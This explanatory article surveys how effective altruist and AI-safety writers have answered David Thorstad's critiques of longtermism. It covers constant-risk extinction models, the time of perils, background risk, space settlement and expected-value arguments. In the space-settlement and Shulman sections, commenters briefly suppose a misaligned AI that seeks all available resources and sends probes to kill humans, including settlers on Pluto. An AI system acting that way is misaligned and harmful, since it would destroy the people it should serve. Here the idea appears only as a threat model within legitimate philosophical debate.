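# Responses to David Thorstad's Reflective Altruism from effective altruist and AI-safety writers

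## What does Reflective Altruism argue, and how have effective altruists received it?

Reflective Altruism is a blog by David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who previously worked at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Thorstad started it in 2022 to criticise views and practices within effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good. Much of the discussion of his work takes place on the EA Forum, the movement's main website for debate.

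The blog's main target is longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism adds that this priority usually outweighs near-term benefits. Longtermists give special weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. If humanity survives, vastly more people might live in the future than are alive today, so even slightly improving the odds of survival can seem more valuable than anything else a donor could fund. Thorstad calls this conclusion the astronomical value thesis, the claim that efforts to reduce existential risk have astronomically high expected value, where expected value weights each outcome by its probability.

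Thorstad grants his opponents far more than most critics do. In a *Blog update* written when the blog was five months old, he accepts or sympathises with consequentialism (results determine what one ought to do), totalism (a world is better the more well-being it contains in total), maximising expected value, and even fanaticism (letting tiny probabilities of enormous value decide what to do). He mostly disputes longtermists' numbers and forecasts, so they cannot answer him just by defending their moral theory.

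Thorstad groups his posts into series and lists more than a dozen of them in *Blog update* (2024). "Exaggerating the risks" disputes high estimates of the danger from climate change, AI and engineered pathogens. Others cover billionaire philanthropy, sexual harassment and exclusion in the movement, and what effective altruists call epistemics, meaning how a community forms its beliefs. Several summarize Thorstad's academic papers, including one on self-improving AI and one on the scope of longtermism, the set of decisions in which the best option does most of its good in the long-term future. He considers the papers much better than the blog.

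### The constant-risk model

Most replies address an argument from Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), later published in a journal as "High risk, low reward". Existential risk pessimism is the view that existential risk per century is very high, for example 20%. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate is close to that, at one in six by 2100. Thorstad argues that, contrary to what one would expect, pessimism does nothing to strengthen the case for reducing the risk and often weakens it.

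The model, which Thorstad takes from Ord and Tom Adamczewski, assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v, that humanity faces the same risk r of extinction in every century, and that nothing of value follows extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

v(1−r) + v(1−r)² + v(1−r)³ + … = v(1−r)/r.

At r = 0.2 that comes to 4v, four centuries' worth. At r = 0.001 it comes to 999v.

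If a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1−f)r, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, humanity's chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving is worth this century's value plus the expected value of all later centuries, which is v + v(1−r)/r = v/r. The project is therefore worth fr × v/r, and since r cancels, this equals fv.

With r = 0.2 and f = 0.1, risk this century falls from 20% to 18%. Survival is worth 5v, so the value of the future rises from 0.8 × 5v = 4v to 0.82 × 5v = 4.1v, a gain of a tenth of one century's value. With r = 0.001, the same proportional cut lowers the risk only from 0.1% to 0.09%, but survival is worth 1,000v, so the gain is again 0.1v. When risk is higher, a given proportional cut raises the chance of survival more, but survival is worth less by the same factor. Reducing this century's risk alone can't be worth more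 than v.

The pessimist's case is even weaker if we compare equal cuts in percentage points, which a pessimist might call fairer on the grounds that halving a 20% risk is harder than halving a 2% risk. Removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one doesn't help much either. At a risk of 20% per century, a 10% cut is worth 0.5v if value grows in proportion to time and 4.5v if it grows with the square of time. The second assumption yields enormous values only for optimists, and at a risk of 0.2% per century the cut is worth 49,950v. Even if the project lowered risk by a tenth in every future century, as Thorstad allows, it would be worth only five-ninths of v to a pessimist who puts the risk at 20%.

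Thorstad thinks the most plausible way to avoid this conclusion is the time of perils hypothesis, the idea that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. He thinks the hypothesis is probably false, and much of the later debate is about whether he is right.

The model can still justify plenty of existential risk work, because v is itself huge. A century with ten billion people contains 10¹² life-years. Thorstad takes about $100 per life-year as a benchmark for the best global health charities. By that benchmark, a project that cut this century's risk by a tenth would be worth up to ten trillion dollars, while one that cut it by one part in a trillion would be worth $100. The case for existential risk work therefore depends on showing that spending a realistic sum would achieve a large enough f, and the size of the future is no longer a reason to ignore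 that question. Thorstad made a similar point under the earlier update, writing that even a 1% chance of extinction this century should be "life-alteringly frightening" on many moral views, including his own.

### The three mistakes

A companion paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023), turns from the general model to published calculations. It later appeared in *Ethics*, a leading philosophy journal.

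One mistake is to use cumulative risk, the chance of catastrophe at some point over a very long span, instead of period risk, the chance within a century or so that people today can influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2013 that if Earth can support 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. This works only if the reduction applies to the whole billion years over which those lives would be lived. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk per century has to be below about two in a million, some hundred thousand times lower than the pessimists' estimates.

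Another is to ignore background risk, the risk of extinction from causes other than the one an intervention addresses. If a biosecurity programme saves humanity from a pandemic, humanity may still die out in a nuclear war, so the programme should not get credit for all the centuries that could have followed. Thorstad's example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the cost per life-year of a $250 billion programme that lowers biological risk by 1%, using three models of how often biological catastrophes would occur. The table gives their original figures in dollars per life-year, then the figures with total risk set at 20% per century, then the figures if the programme also affects only the present century.

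| Model of biological risk | Original | Total risk of 20% | Total risk of 20%, effect on this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.125–5 | 50–200 | 250–1,000 |
| Model 2 | 31–1,600 | 12,500–625,000 | 60,000–3.1 million |
| Model 3 | 18–50 | 7,100–20,000 | 35,000–100,000 |

The correction matters more to people who are more pessimistic. If total risk is 1% per century, accounting for it leaves the third model's figure at $18 to $50, and only the restriction to this century raises it, to between $1,800 and $5,000. People who think humanity is fairly safe can therefore dismiss most of the complaint about background risk, unlike those who put the risk at one in six.

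The last mistake is to neglect population dynamics by estimating the future population as the number of people a region could support multiplied by the time they might live there. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, illustrates the size of the future with five million stick figures, each representing ten billion lives. Thorstad contrasts this with a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who assume that fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman. Under that assumption, only twenty to thirty billion people, or two to three stick figures, have yet to be born.

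These corrections overlap, so their effects cannot simply be multiplied. At 20% risk per century and ten billion lives a century, the expected number of future lives is forty billion, and falling fertility reduces it by only a small further factor. At 0.1% risk, the expected number is about ten trillion, and the demographic projection reduces it by a factor of several hundred.

### Reception on the EA Forum

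Effective altruists have mostly been warm about the blog and undecided about its conclusions. Thorstad originally called it Ineffective Altruism but changed the name after readers told him it gave the wrong idea of the contents. Commenting on the earlier update, Vasco, who puts great weight on total utilitarianism and is the kind of reader Thorstad is writing for, said the series on existential risk pessimism was valuable. Vasco had never found the usual objections to longtermism persuasive because they rest on moral premises that a total utilitarian rejects. In *JWS's shortform*, JWS put Thorstad among the year's best writers outside the forum, while noting that the two sometimes disagreed in the blog's comments.

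In a comment under the December 2024 update, an admirer called mhendric wrote that 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser in the movement, and Open Philanthropy, one of its large funders, seemed to have briefly acknowledged the papers and then ignored them. Mhendric argued that a natural response to the *Ethics* paper would have been to adjust existing cost-effectiveness models, or build new ones, to include background risk. Mhendric had seen no such models and asked to be sent any that existed, but nobody in the thread supplied one.

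Jonas Hallgren, who works on AI safety, raised the opposite complaint there: Thorstad sometimes passed over the core claims of longtermism, and some of his arguments seemed to depend on discounting future welfare or on caring only about people who will exist anyway. Thorstad replied that he relies on neither view, because he thinks both are false. Hallgren also asked about Ord's forum posts on the long-term future. Thorstad said he would like to see them turned into research papers, and that he chooses which arguments to engage with largely by whether their authors can get them into top journals and conferences. This is a reasonable rule for an academic with limited time, but it means his papers may not address some arguments that many effective altruists find convincing.

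Thorstad does not post the blog to the forum himself. When a reader suggested it, he answered that he is not an effective altruist and needs some distance from that readership, but that others were welcome to share whatever they liked. An account called Unofficial Reflective Altruism Cross-Poster has shared some recent posts there. In December 2025 it posted Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, on small probabilities of vast value, with a note that it has no affiliation with Thorstad or the blog. Because Thorstad writes these posts but does not choose to start the threads, his silence in a thread is weak evidence that he has no answer.

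### The Manifund grant and Wytham Abbey

While still at Oxford, Thorstad asked for $1,000 on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, to cover two years of web hosting and similar costs. He warned donors that if they thought near-term existential risk was very high, he might be "among the worst people ever born". Donations passed the target within twelve hours.

Austin Chen of Manifund, who had offered $2,000, wrote that the blog helped keep effective altruist and longtermist causes honest, despite his many disagreements with it. He agreed with much of what Thorstad had written about peer review in the movement's publications, and praised him as thoughtful and responsive to feedback. An effective altruist charity had bought Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford, as a conference venue, and many critics attacked the purchase as extravagant. Chen rejected Thorstad's criticism of it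 but gave no reasons, and Thorstad's reply thanked him without addressing the point. Chen also wrote that he had perhaps been too hasty in giving the largest amount and might have preferred $1,000.

### Scott Alexander and the Manifest speakers

In 2024 Thorstad began a series on "human biodiversity", the claim that racial groups differ by nature in traits such as intelligence. He calls it the latest form of race science. The series has caused more anger than any of his mathematical arguments.

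One post argues that Scott Alexander, who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, has been sympathetic to such views. It opens with a leaked private email that Alexander allegedly wrote. Under the 2024 update, a user called justsaying called the coverage unfair and unethical, said that the case rested almost entirely on the email, and objected that Alexander had pushed back against these discussions. Thorstad answered that he had used several sources, had labelled the email as alleged, and knew of no denial. He added that Alexander had declined his invitation to comment. He agreed that Alexander had written a well-known criticism of the reactionary movement, but said the post already mentioned it, and he withdrew nothing. Declining to comment is weak evidence that Alexander wrote the email, though Thorstad had promised a correction and a public apology if he was wrong.

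Another commenter, Jason, defended the procedure and asked justsaying for examples of the pushback. David Mathers mostly accepted Thorstad's reading of Alexander. He objected to the suggestion that the post damaged Thorstad's credibility elsewhere, arguing that readers can check philosophical arguments for themselves.

The more useful criticism came from Evan Gaensbauer, who had posted a link to the piece on the forum at an anonymous person's request, where users downvoted it. Gaensbauer thought that some of the evidence had merit but that Thorstad exaggerated how well it represented Alexander's convictions, in one case by treating a mostly joking Tumblr post as serious. He also thought that Thorstad should have made it clearer that most of Alexander's readers seem to oppose the views in question, and should have focused on showing that those views were wrong rather than unsavoury.

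The dispute over Manifest, an annual conference on prediction markets, is about whom the organisers invite. In a forum comment, Thorstad listed invitations from 2023 to 2026. The organisers invited the political writer Richard Hanania to speak in 2023, changed this to a book signing after protests, had him back as a special guest in 2024, and gave him a talk in 2025. Jonathan Anomaly, who lectures on the genetic screening of embryos, spoke in 2023 and 2024. The physicist Stephen Hsu spoke in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and the genetics writer Razib Khan in 2024 and 2026. *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024*, an attendee's independent account, gives a similar picture. It labels eight special guests across Manifest and a sister event as eugenics or human biodiversity speakers, leaving out Hsu as a less clear case.

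Chen, who had funded the blog, defended Manifest. *Austin Chen on winning and SBF*, a podcast announcement, places him behind the scenes at the event. His June 2024 post, *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?*, answers press coverage and a forum review rather than Thorstad. Chen goes through the guests one at a time. He had heard Anomaly speak about embryo screening and was impressed that it was close to viable. He wanted Brian Chau, an opponent of pausing AI development, to debate Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause. His co-founder had invited Hsu and Khan. This is a credible enough account of how each invitation came about, but the charge is that so many of the guests share a set of views about race, and a separate reason for each guest does not explain that pattern.

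The clearest concession came before Chen's defence. In *Nathan Young's Quick takes*, Young recalls objecting on the organisers' chat server to Hanania as a main speaker, and holding votes there. The median user agreed with him, and Hanania did not speak. According to Thorstad, this lasted until 2025. By then some objectors had softened. Mathers, who had strongly disagreed with the original invitation, later wrote that Hanania had "certainly improved a lot".

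Young came to a milder view of the Manifest conference as a whole. In *All of Nathan Young's Comments + Replies*, Young says that people should discuss ugly or difficult topics and that Manifest has set acceptable limits on that discussion, though it is probably too early to judge. Another forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, defended Thorstad in reply, calling Young's phrase an inaccurate euphemism and arguing that nobody could dismiss Thorstad as a drive-by critic after his years of work on the movement. Young neither endorses nor rejects Thorstad's work in general, but often finds what Thorstad cites valuable.

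## Will extinction risk fall if humanity survives the coming centuries?

In August 2022 Thorstad adapted "Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils" for the EA Forum and invited readers to propose models that would defend the pessimist's position. The forum's wiki entry *Time of perils* lists 67 comments on the post. Hardly anyone disputed the algebra, but most critics argued that risk will fall, which would mean the constant-risk result is correct but applies to a future few people expect.

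One commenter doubted that many effective altruists hold the view Thorstad criticizes. Thorstad had defined pessimism in terms of risk per century, but Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk covers only about the next hundred years. Ord also gives humanity an even chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. These figures imply that if humanity gets through this century, it has a 60% chance of surviving all later ones, so Ord already believes in a time of perils. Thorstad agreed that his definition was misleading. He said he had limited it to this century in a first draft, but this made the paper clumsy and revealed its conclusion too early. The question is then whether pessimists have good reasons to believe in a time of perils.

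### How short and how safe?

Suppose that risk is r per century for N centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to s. As in the constant-risk model, a project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by fr. Humanity must then survive N−1 more dangerous centuries, with probability (1−r)ᴺ⁻¹, to reach a safe future worth v(1−s)/s. The safe future therefore contributes

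fr × (1−r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1−s)/s

to the project's value, and the dangerous centuries add at most fv. The table gives Thorstad's results for a 10% cut in a risk of 20%, in multiples of v.

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad concludes that the hypothesis helps the pessimist only if the danger is short and the later risk is very low.

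A commenter noticed that a short time of perils also reverses Thorstad's finding that pessimism about risk doesn't strengthen the case for reducing it. If the danger lasts N centuries, with a risk of r in each, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is roughly proportional to r(1−r)ᴺ⁻¹, which rises with r as long as N is less than 1/r. If the danger lasts two centuries, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth about eight times as much as cutting a 2% risk by a tenth.

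A later forum post, by someone sympathetic to longtermism and total utilitarianism, adopted Thorstad's points about background risk and shrinking populations and plotted the results over ranges of values. The author added that a project's effects may fade. In models where a project lowers risk in every future century, letting the effect shrink by 1% per century removed 80% to 97% of the project's value. The author accepted that a short time of perils avoids both problems, because the project then has to work only while the danger lasts, but thought the necessary fall in risk was speculative.

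According to *Summary*, a digest on the forum, Thorstad's journal version examines three arguments that risk will fall. One appeals to space settlement and another to humanity's growing wisdom. The third comes from a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which existential risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so a society that allocates its resources well moves workers into safety and eventually drives risk towards zero. Thorstad ranks this among the best arguments for falling risk. He objects that pessimists mostly fear AI and engineered pathogens, and that these dangers grow with technology rather than consumption. If technology replaces consumption in the model, its main theorems no longer follow. The model then no longer proves that risk will fall, but this doesn't show that risk would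 stay high.

Mark Xu reached a similar conclusion to Aschenbrenner's without a formal model. Xu thought it strange to hold risk constant after the perils, since a larger population is harder to wipe out and richer people will spend more on staying alive. Thorstad asked for an explicit model and replied that in most models, humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if risk keeps falling at least exponentially, and fast enough. In fact, a slower fall can be enough. If risk starts at 20% and falls with the square of time (20%, 5%, 2.2% and so on), humanity has a 70% chance of never going extinct, though a risk that fell only in proportion to time would eventually kill everyone. Xu granted that the case for longtermism is much weaker if later risk is constant, but still thought it strong, because a later century might be worth a billion times as much as this one.

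### The prior and the bet

The commenter weeatquince asked what follows if the time of perils has only a small chance of being real. Thorstad granted that a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version would, on many assumptions, give reducing existential risk astronomical value. That value depends heavily on what the safe future is worth. If later risk were one in a million per century and every century were worth v, the safe future would be worth a million v. A one-in-a-million chance of it would then add only 0.02v to the value of a 10% cut in a 20% risk. With Xu's factor of a billion, it would add 20 million v.

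Thorstad did not think this settled the matter, partly because he hopes to remove further orders of magnitude with other objections. He also stressed that the form of the hypothesis matters, because risk might fall by a factor of ten thousand and then occasionally rise again. If it stayed at 0.01% per century but returned to 20% every hundredth century, the safe future would be worth about 480v instead of about 10,000v. He found it hard to see why risk would stay low without help from AI, since new dangerous technologies and reckless leaders will keep appearing.

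He then argued that the hypothesis has a very low prior, the probability it deserves before anyone argues for it, because few quantities in nature rise, drop almost to nothing and stay there forever. He thought most people would give the hypothesis less than a one-in-a-million chance without a supporting argument, perhaps less than one in a billion. Longtermists therefore have to argue for it rather than just assign it the probability they need.

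One critic replied that the alternatives are strange too. Risk must have been low for most of human history, or we would not be here, so anyone who accepts that it is high today already believes in one sudden change. Risk could then either stay high or fall again, and the critic saw no reason to give the fall less than a 10% chance. Another commenter pointed out that many simple patterns favour lasting danger, including steady growth, slow oscillation and rare jumps. The critic conceded that overlooking oscillation was "a pretty large mistake", and that priors alone might justify between 90% and 99.9% confidence against the hypothesis, which still leaves it far more likely than Thorstad's one in a million. The other commenter doubted that the exercise was worth much if it ignored how technology develops.

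A commenter who took Thorstad to give the time of perils hypothesis a one in 100,000 chance offered him a bet. Thorstad would pay $2,000 if within ten years he came to think the hypothesis more likely than not, and would otherwise collect $1. A person's credence today should equal the credence they expect, on average, to have later. Someone with a credence of one in 100,000 should therefore see at most a one in 50,000 chance of that credence rising to one half, so their expected payment on the bet would be at most four cents.

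Another commenter objected that the people around Thorstad might change his mind without any new evidence. The bet was also based on a misreading. Thorstad had attributed the figure of one in 100,000 to an imagined longtermist, and his own lower numbers described a prior before any argument. He did not take up the offer in the thread.

### Shulman's reply

Carl Shulman, who writes on catastrophic risk, gave the fullest list of reasons to expect safety in a comment on another essay, *The discount rate is not zero*. The essay puts the long-run risk of catastrophe at one in 10,000 per year and estimates that humanity will last another 8,200 years. It also argues that old threats linger, people keep inventing new ones, and dangerous technology keeps getting cheaper. Shulman replied on 2 September 2022, and three days later someone copied his reply into Thorstad's thread.

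Shulman thinks that if civilisation survives, the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries. He expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters, and cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation to stop pathogens. Better technology will also let neutral countries survive a nuclear winter. If factories can make most things locally, industry can recover after a disruption. Space settlement will prevent a disaster in one place from spreading everywhere. Aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues the goals people want it to, will block misaligned AI and many other threats. AI police systems could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. Shulman also expects the world to keep changing until it reaches a stable arrangement.

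Most of these mechanisms make particular disasters easier to survive, but they don't rule out someone eventually inventing something that defeats them. The case for lasting safety depends almost entirely on AI enforcement. One reader suggested that attacks by misaligned AI could alone carry a risk of 1% to 5% per century. Shulman answered that a rogue system would arrive in a world where aligned systems vastly outnumbered it and already controlled the resources it needed to grow.

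He put the risk in such a world at about one in a million per century, excluding the possibility that we live in a simulation someone could shut down. He called this possibility a hole in the argument and a good reason not to describe the future as fifty orders of magnitude more important than the present.

If civilisation became safe, with an extinction risk of one in a million per century, it would last a hundred million years on average. With an even chance of becoming safe, its expected lifespan would be fifty million years, which is almost as long on a logarithmic scale. Shulman therefore argued that the opposing view depends on well over 99% confidence that civilisation never becomes safe. He considered even 50% confidence doubtful. At his estimate of later risk, expecting only about 8,200 more years would require over 99.99% confidence.

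The same reasoning applies to Thorstad's model. If there is a 1% chance that surviving this century leads straight to Shulman's safe state, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth about 200v. To keep the cut's value below v, Thorstad must be more than 99.995% confident that survival won't lead there. His prior for the safe state is low enough, so the result depends on how far Shulman's mechanisms should raise it. Shulman gives each mechanism about a line and leaves out much of the supporting argument. But a sketch of a plausible mechanism can easily raise a one-in-a-million prior to one in a thousand, which would make the cut worth about 20v. The original essay's author later added that its risk estimates were weak and its discount rate might be far too high or too low.

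Shulman also cited a paper by the climate economist Martin Weitzman on how to discount the future when the right rate is uncertain. Weitzman shows that the lowest plausible rate dominates over long periods. This is because we should average the chances of survival under each rate, rather than the rates themselves, and the chances under high rates soon shrink to almost nothing.

The following example uses numbers from Matthew Rendall's *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024). The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% per year. At that rate, humanity has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's figure is at least ten times too high, and at 0.01% per year the chance is about 37%. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the two chances, which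 gives about 18%. Averaging the rates to 0.055% would wrongly give 0.4%. An 18% chance is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.017% per year, much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's.

### Survival as evidence

A commenter in Thorstad's thread raised a related objection, that centuries are not independent trials like rolls of a die. If humanity survives eighty centuries that we thought carried a 10% risk each, the risk was probably lower than we thought. The commenter compared this to forecasting a basketball season. If a team we expect to win 30% of its games wins more than half, it was probably better than we thought, and a forecast that treats each game as a separate 30% chance leaves out that possibility.

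Someone who initially thinks annual extinction risks of 0.1% and 0.01% are equally likely should be about 71% confident in the lower rate after humanity survives a thousand years, and over 99.9% confident after ten thousand. The average risk across the futures in which humanity survives can therefore fall over time even if the risk within each possible future stays constant.

This objection supports existential risk work less than it seems to. Suppose we think it equally likely that risk is 20% per century forever or 0.01% per century forever. Cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 0.1v in either case, so it must be worth 0.1v overall. Averaging first gives 50v, because the average value of surviving this century is about 5,000v and the cut lowers the average risk by about one percentage point. That figure is wrong because it combines the extra chance of survival in the dangerous world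 with the long future of the safe one. One commenter made this point in the thread and credited a friend.

Uncertainty about a constant rate of extinction risk therefore makes the expected future longer, but it doesn't make reducing risk this century more valuable. That would require a single future in which risk is high now and low later, which Shulman's mechanisms describe but the basketball argument alone does not.

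### Would space settlement make humanity safe?

Thorstad agrees that settlements on several planets would protect humanity from asteroids and other natural disasters. But Ord puts natural risk at only one in 10,000 over the next century. The pessimist worries mainly about engineered pandemics and AI. Thorstad doubts that a Mars colony would reduce those dangers by a factor of a thousand or more, since something that can kill everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars.

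How much settlements help depends on whether the same disaster can strike all of them. If ten settlements each faced an independent 20% risk per century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about one in ten million. But if they also faced a 1% risk per century of a disaster that destroys them all, total risk could never fall below 1%, however many settlements there were. In Thorstad's table, a 1% risk per century limits the value of the cut to 1.6v, even if risk falls to that level after only two dangerous centuries.

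Commenters in 2022 mostly argued about how quickly people could settle space. Weeatquince thought that people might spread beyond the solar system within five to ten centuries. Another commenter imagined the number of settlements doubling every century. Thorstad replied that this would mean about a million settlements in twenty centuries, although the nearest star system is more than four light years away. The commenter said that the doubling did not have to continue, because about ten settlements would remove nearly all the risk from disasters not deliberately aimed at every settlement. Someone else suggested that settlements would end the danger from accidental lab leaks. Thorstad asked whether a leak really had a one in thirty chance of killing nearly everyone by 2100, and the commenter called the idea a guess and declined to endorse it.

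*Space settlement and the time of perils* (Rendall 2024) concentrated on disasters that strike everyone. Rendall argued that warfare across great distances is slow, and that worlds with little to do with each other have few reasons to fight. Misaligned AI or a destructive ideology might spread by radio, but only if someone received the transmission. Some settlers would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or to preserve humanity, and might cut off contact on purpose. The future would be very large even if only a few such settlements lasted.

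In the comments, titotal objected that an AI trying to kill everyone could send automated probes, which travel more easily than colonists. A spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall answered that few attackers would have a reason to hunt down hermits, and that defenders would see them coming. Titotal replied that an AI that wants all available resources would have a reason to kill people on Pluto as well as on Earth. Kai Williams added that a settlement on another planet needs technology at least as good as ours to survive, which is a problem for Rendall's idea that some settlers might live safely with primitive tools.

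JordanStone argued that more settlements could increase the risk, because any of them might build something that destroys them all. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per century of doing so, a million settlements would face a 63% risk of extinction per century. Rendall doubted that attackers would usually have the advantage over the distances between settlements. In his post, he had granted that settlement might create worse risks than it removes and might spread suffering.

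The argument from isolation gives a reason to think that safety is possible, but little reason to expect it soon. If risk stays at 20% per century until the twentieth century from now, humanity has only about a 1% chance of getting that far. Hermit settlements could make up for this delay, but only if they were very safe. A 10% cut would still be worth almost 300v if later risk fell to one in a million per century.

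### Risks that humanity faces only once

*Extinction risk and longtermism* also uses Owen Cotton-Barratt's distinction between state risks and transition risks. A state risk recurs for as long as a condition lasts. For example, the risk of nuclear war recurs while countries keep nuclear weapons. A transition risk comes only once, while the world passes through a change. If the arrival of AI smarter than any human carries a single 10% risk of extinction, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving it. Treating that as a 10% risk in every century lowers the chance of survival to 35% after ten centuries and 0.5% after fifty.

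Rendall adds that such AI may be impossible, and that this uncertainty too should not be modelled as repeated trials, since whether it is possible does not change from century to century. He also objects that Thorstad treats all existential catastrophes as extinction. A nuclear war could ruin civilisation but leave survivors whose descendants persist for a very long time, and policies that affect those people, or other species, would still matter.

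Surviving the AI transition would not by itself make the future astronomically valuable. Thorstad noted in the thread that Ord's estimates leave a risk of about 8.6% from human causes other than AI. If that risk continued every century, a world with no AI risk would be worth less than 11v. Longtermists therefore also need AI to suppress the remaining dangers. Rendall thinks a benign AI with a permanent advantage over its rivals might do this, and he gives a 5% to 10% probability that something, AI or otherwise, secures humanity's long-term survival. Asked why 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%, he said that it was his subjective judgement and that 0.5% seemed too low.

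Suppose there is a 5% chance that the other development comes after two dangerous centuries and brings risk down to Shulman's one in a million. Then cutting a 20% risk by 10% is worth 800v. Thorstad deliberately left this kind of argument out of the 2022 paper. He wrote that if the other arguments fail, the one about AI becomes more important, and he referred readers to separate work on whether machines will become superintelligent. Cotton-Barratt objected that defeating a few arguments does not show that only AI could make humanity safe, since people might organise themselves into very stable, self-correcting institutions. When Thorstad asked him for the argument, he said he had not worked one out and that the case from AI was by some way the strongest.

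## Is a small chance of a vast future enough to answer him?

Most critics in the 2022 thread tried to show that existential risk will fall. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues that longtermists need only a small chance that it will. *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (Chappell 2025) starts from uncertainty about which model of the future is right. We could estimate extinction risk from humanity's record of never having wiped itself out, from the apparent absence of alien civilisations, from expert opinion, or from the arguments about each danger. In an earlier post, Chappell said he could not tell which approach was best, so he spread his credence across them and arrived at a risk of about 1% this century. He admitted that his numbers were made up. He is just as unsure whether risk will stay constant or fall.

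Expected value averages over all these models. If a model that deserves 1% credence implies vast stakes, they are still vast after we divide them by a hundred, however low the stakes are in the other models, unless one of those models has equally large stakes in the opposite direction. To show that the expected stakes are low, a critic therefore has to show that every high-stakes model is vanishingly unlikely. Chappell thinks the same reasoning applies here as when people insure their houses against fires they don't expect.

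On the figures in *High risk, low reward*, a 1% credence makes a large difference only if it is credence in a short period of danger followed by very low risk. A 10% cut in a 20% risk is worth 0.1v if risk stays constant, but 160v if the danger lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.01% per century. Giving the second model 1% credence and the first 99% yields an average of about 1.7v, seventeen times the constant-risk figure. The average is only 0.26v if risk falls to 0.1% instead, and 0.13v if the danger lasts twenty centuries before risk falls to 0.01%.

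Chappell argues that a hypothesis can be probably false and still dominate an expected value calculation, and he thinks Thorstad's paper ignores this. In the summary of the 2022 version, Thorstad writes that "the time of perils hypothesis is probably false" and concludes that pessimism about existential risk may count against the claim that reducing it is overwhelmingly important. Chappell calls this mistake the "best model fallacy", which means picking the most likely model and calculating expected value from that model alone.

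Thorstad is more cautious in the published version, where he calls the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive". His formula averages over a safe world and a perilous one, weighted by humanity's chance of surviving the dangerous centuries if the hypothesis is true. It has no term for the chance that the hypothesis is false. One passage particularly supports Chappell's reading. Thorstad grants that there is perhaps "some probability" that colonists on Mars would outlive a disaster on Earth, but dismisses such scenarios because they hardly support the large drop in risk that pessimists need. He doesn't consider how much that probability would add to the average.

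### Objections to Chappell's rule

A commenter called TFD pointed out that many moderate losses can together cancel one large gain, even if no single opposite scenario does. We would therefore have to survey the whole range of outcomes to know the total. Chappell agreed that this was the ideal, but said that finite creatures need rules of thumb. TFD then asked whether the claim about a 1% chance was literally true. Chappell answered that it was true of the stakes in that one scenario, but that other parts of the calculation might outweigh them.

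Another reader, tobycrisford, objected that longtermists also have to accept tiny probabilities, because someone with 10% credence in a very long future must think that humanity, once it has survived long enough, is almost certain to survive each further century. Tobycrisford then withdrew the objection after recognizing that risk could fall in inverse proportion to time. The risk would never look absurdly low, and the expected length of the future would still be infinite.

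This conceded too much. If every century is worth v and risk starts at 20% and falls in this way (20%, 16.7%, 14.3% and so on), the expected value of the future grows without limit, but the first million centuries are worth only about 49v in total. With a constant value per century, a vast future on any realistic timescale requires risk to fall much faster. Longtermists therefore can't answer Thorstad just by calling his tiny probabilities overconfident, because their own argument also requires tiny probabilities.

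Anthony DiGiovanni criticized Chappell's treatment of cluelessness, the view that we have no idea whether our actions will make the far future better or worse. Chappell argued that if we give some credence to this view and some to the view that sensible projects tend to help, we should act on the second. DiGiovanni replied that this argument fails if our expectations are imprecise. For example, if reasonable estimates of a project's value run from −100 to 100, another consideration worth 1 moves the range to −99 to 101, so we still can't tell whether the project is good.

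### 10⁵² people

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used similar reasoning against Thorstad's "Three mistakes" paper. Bostrom estimated that the future could contain 10⁵² happy people. Bentham's Bulldog gives that figure a 0.01% chance of being right, so the expected number of people is 10⁴⁸. Lowering extinction risk by one part in 10²⁰ would then create 10²⁸ lives in expectation.

To allow for Thorstad's objections, he guesses a 10% chance that humanity can ever reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone first. Together these divide the total by a hundred. A 1% chance that people will try to create as many happy minds as possible divides it by another hundred, leaving 10²⁴ lives. He adds that even a civilisation lasting only ten thousand years might produce enormous value if it created huge numbers of digital minds. This would not require lasting safety,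 but it depends on another large assumption about the future.

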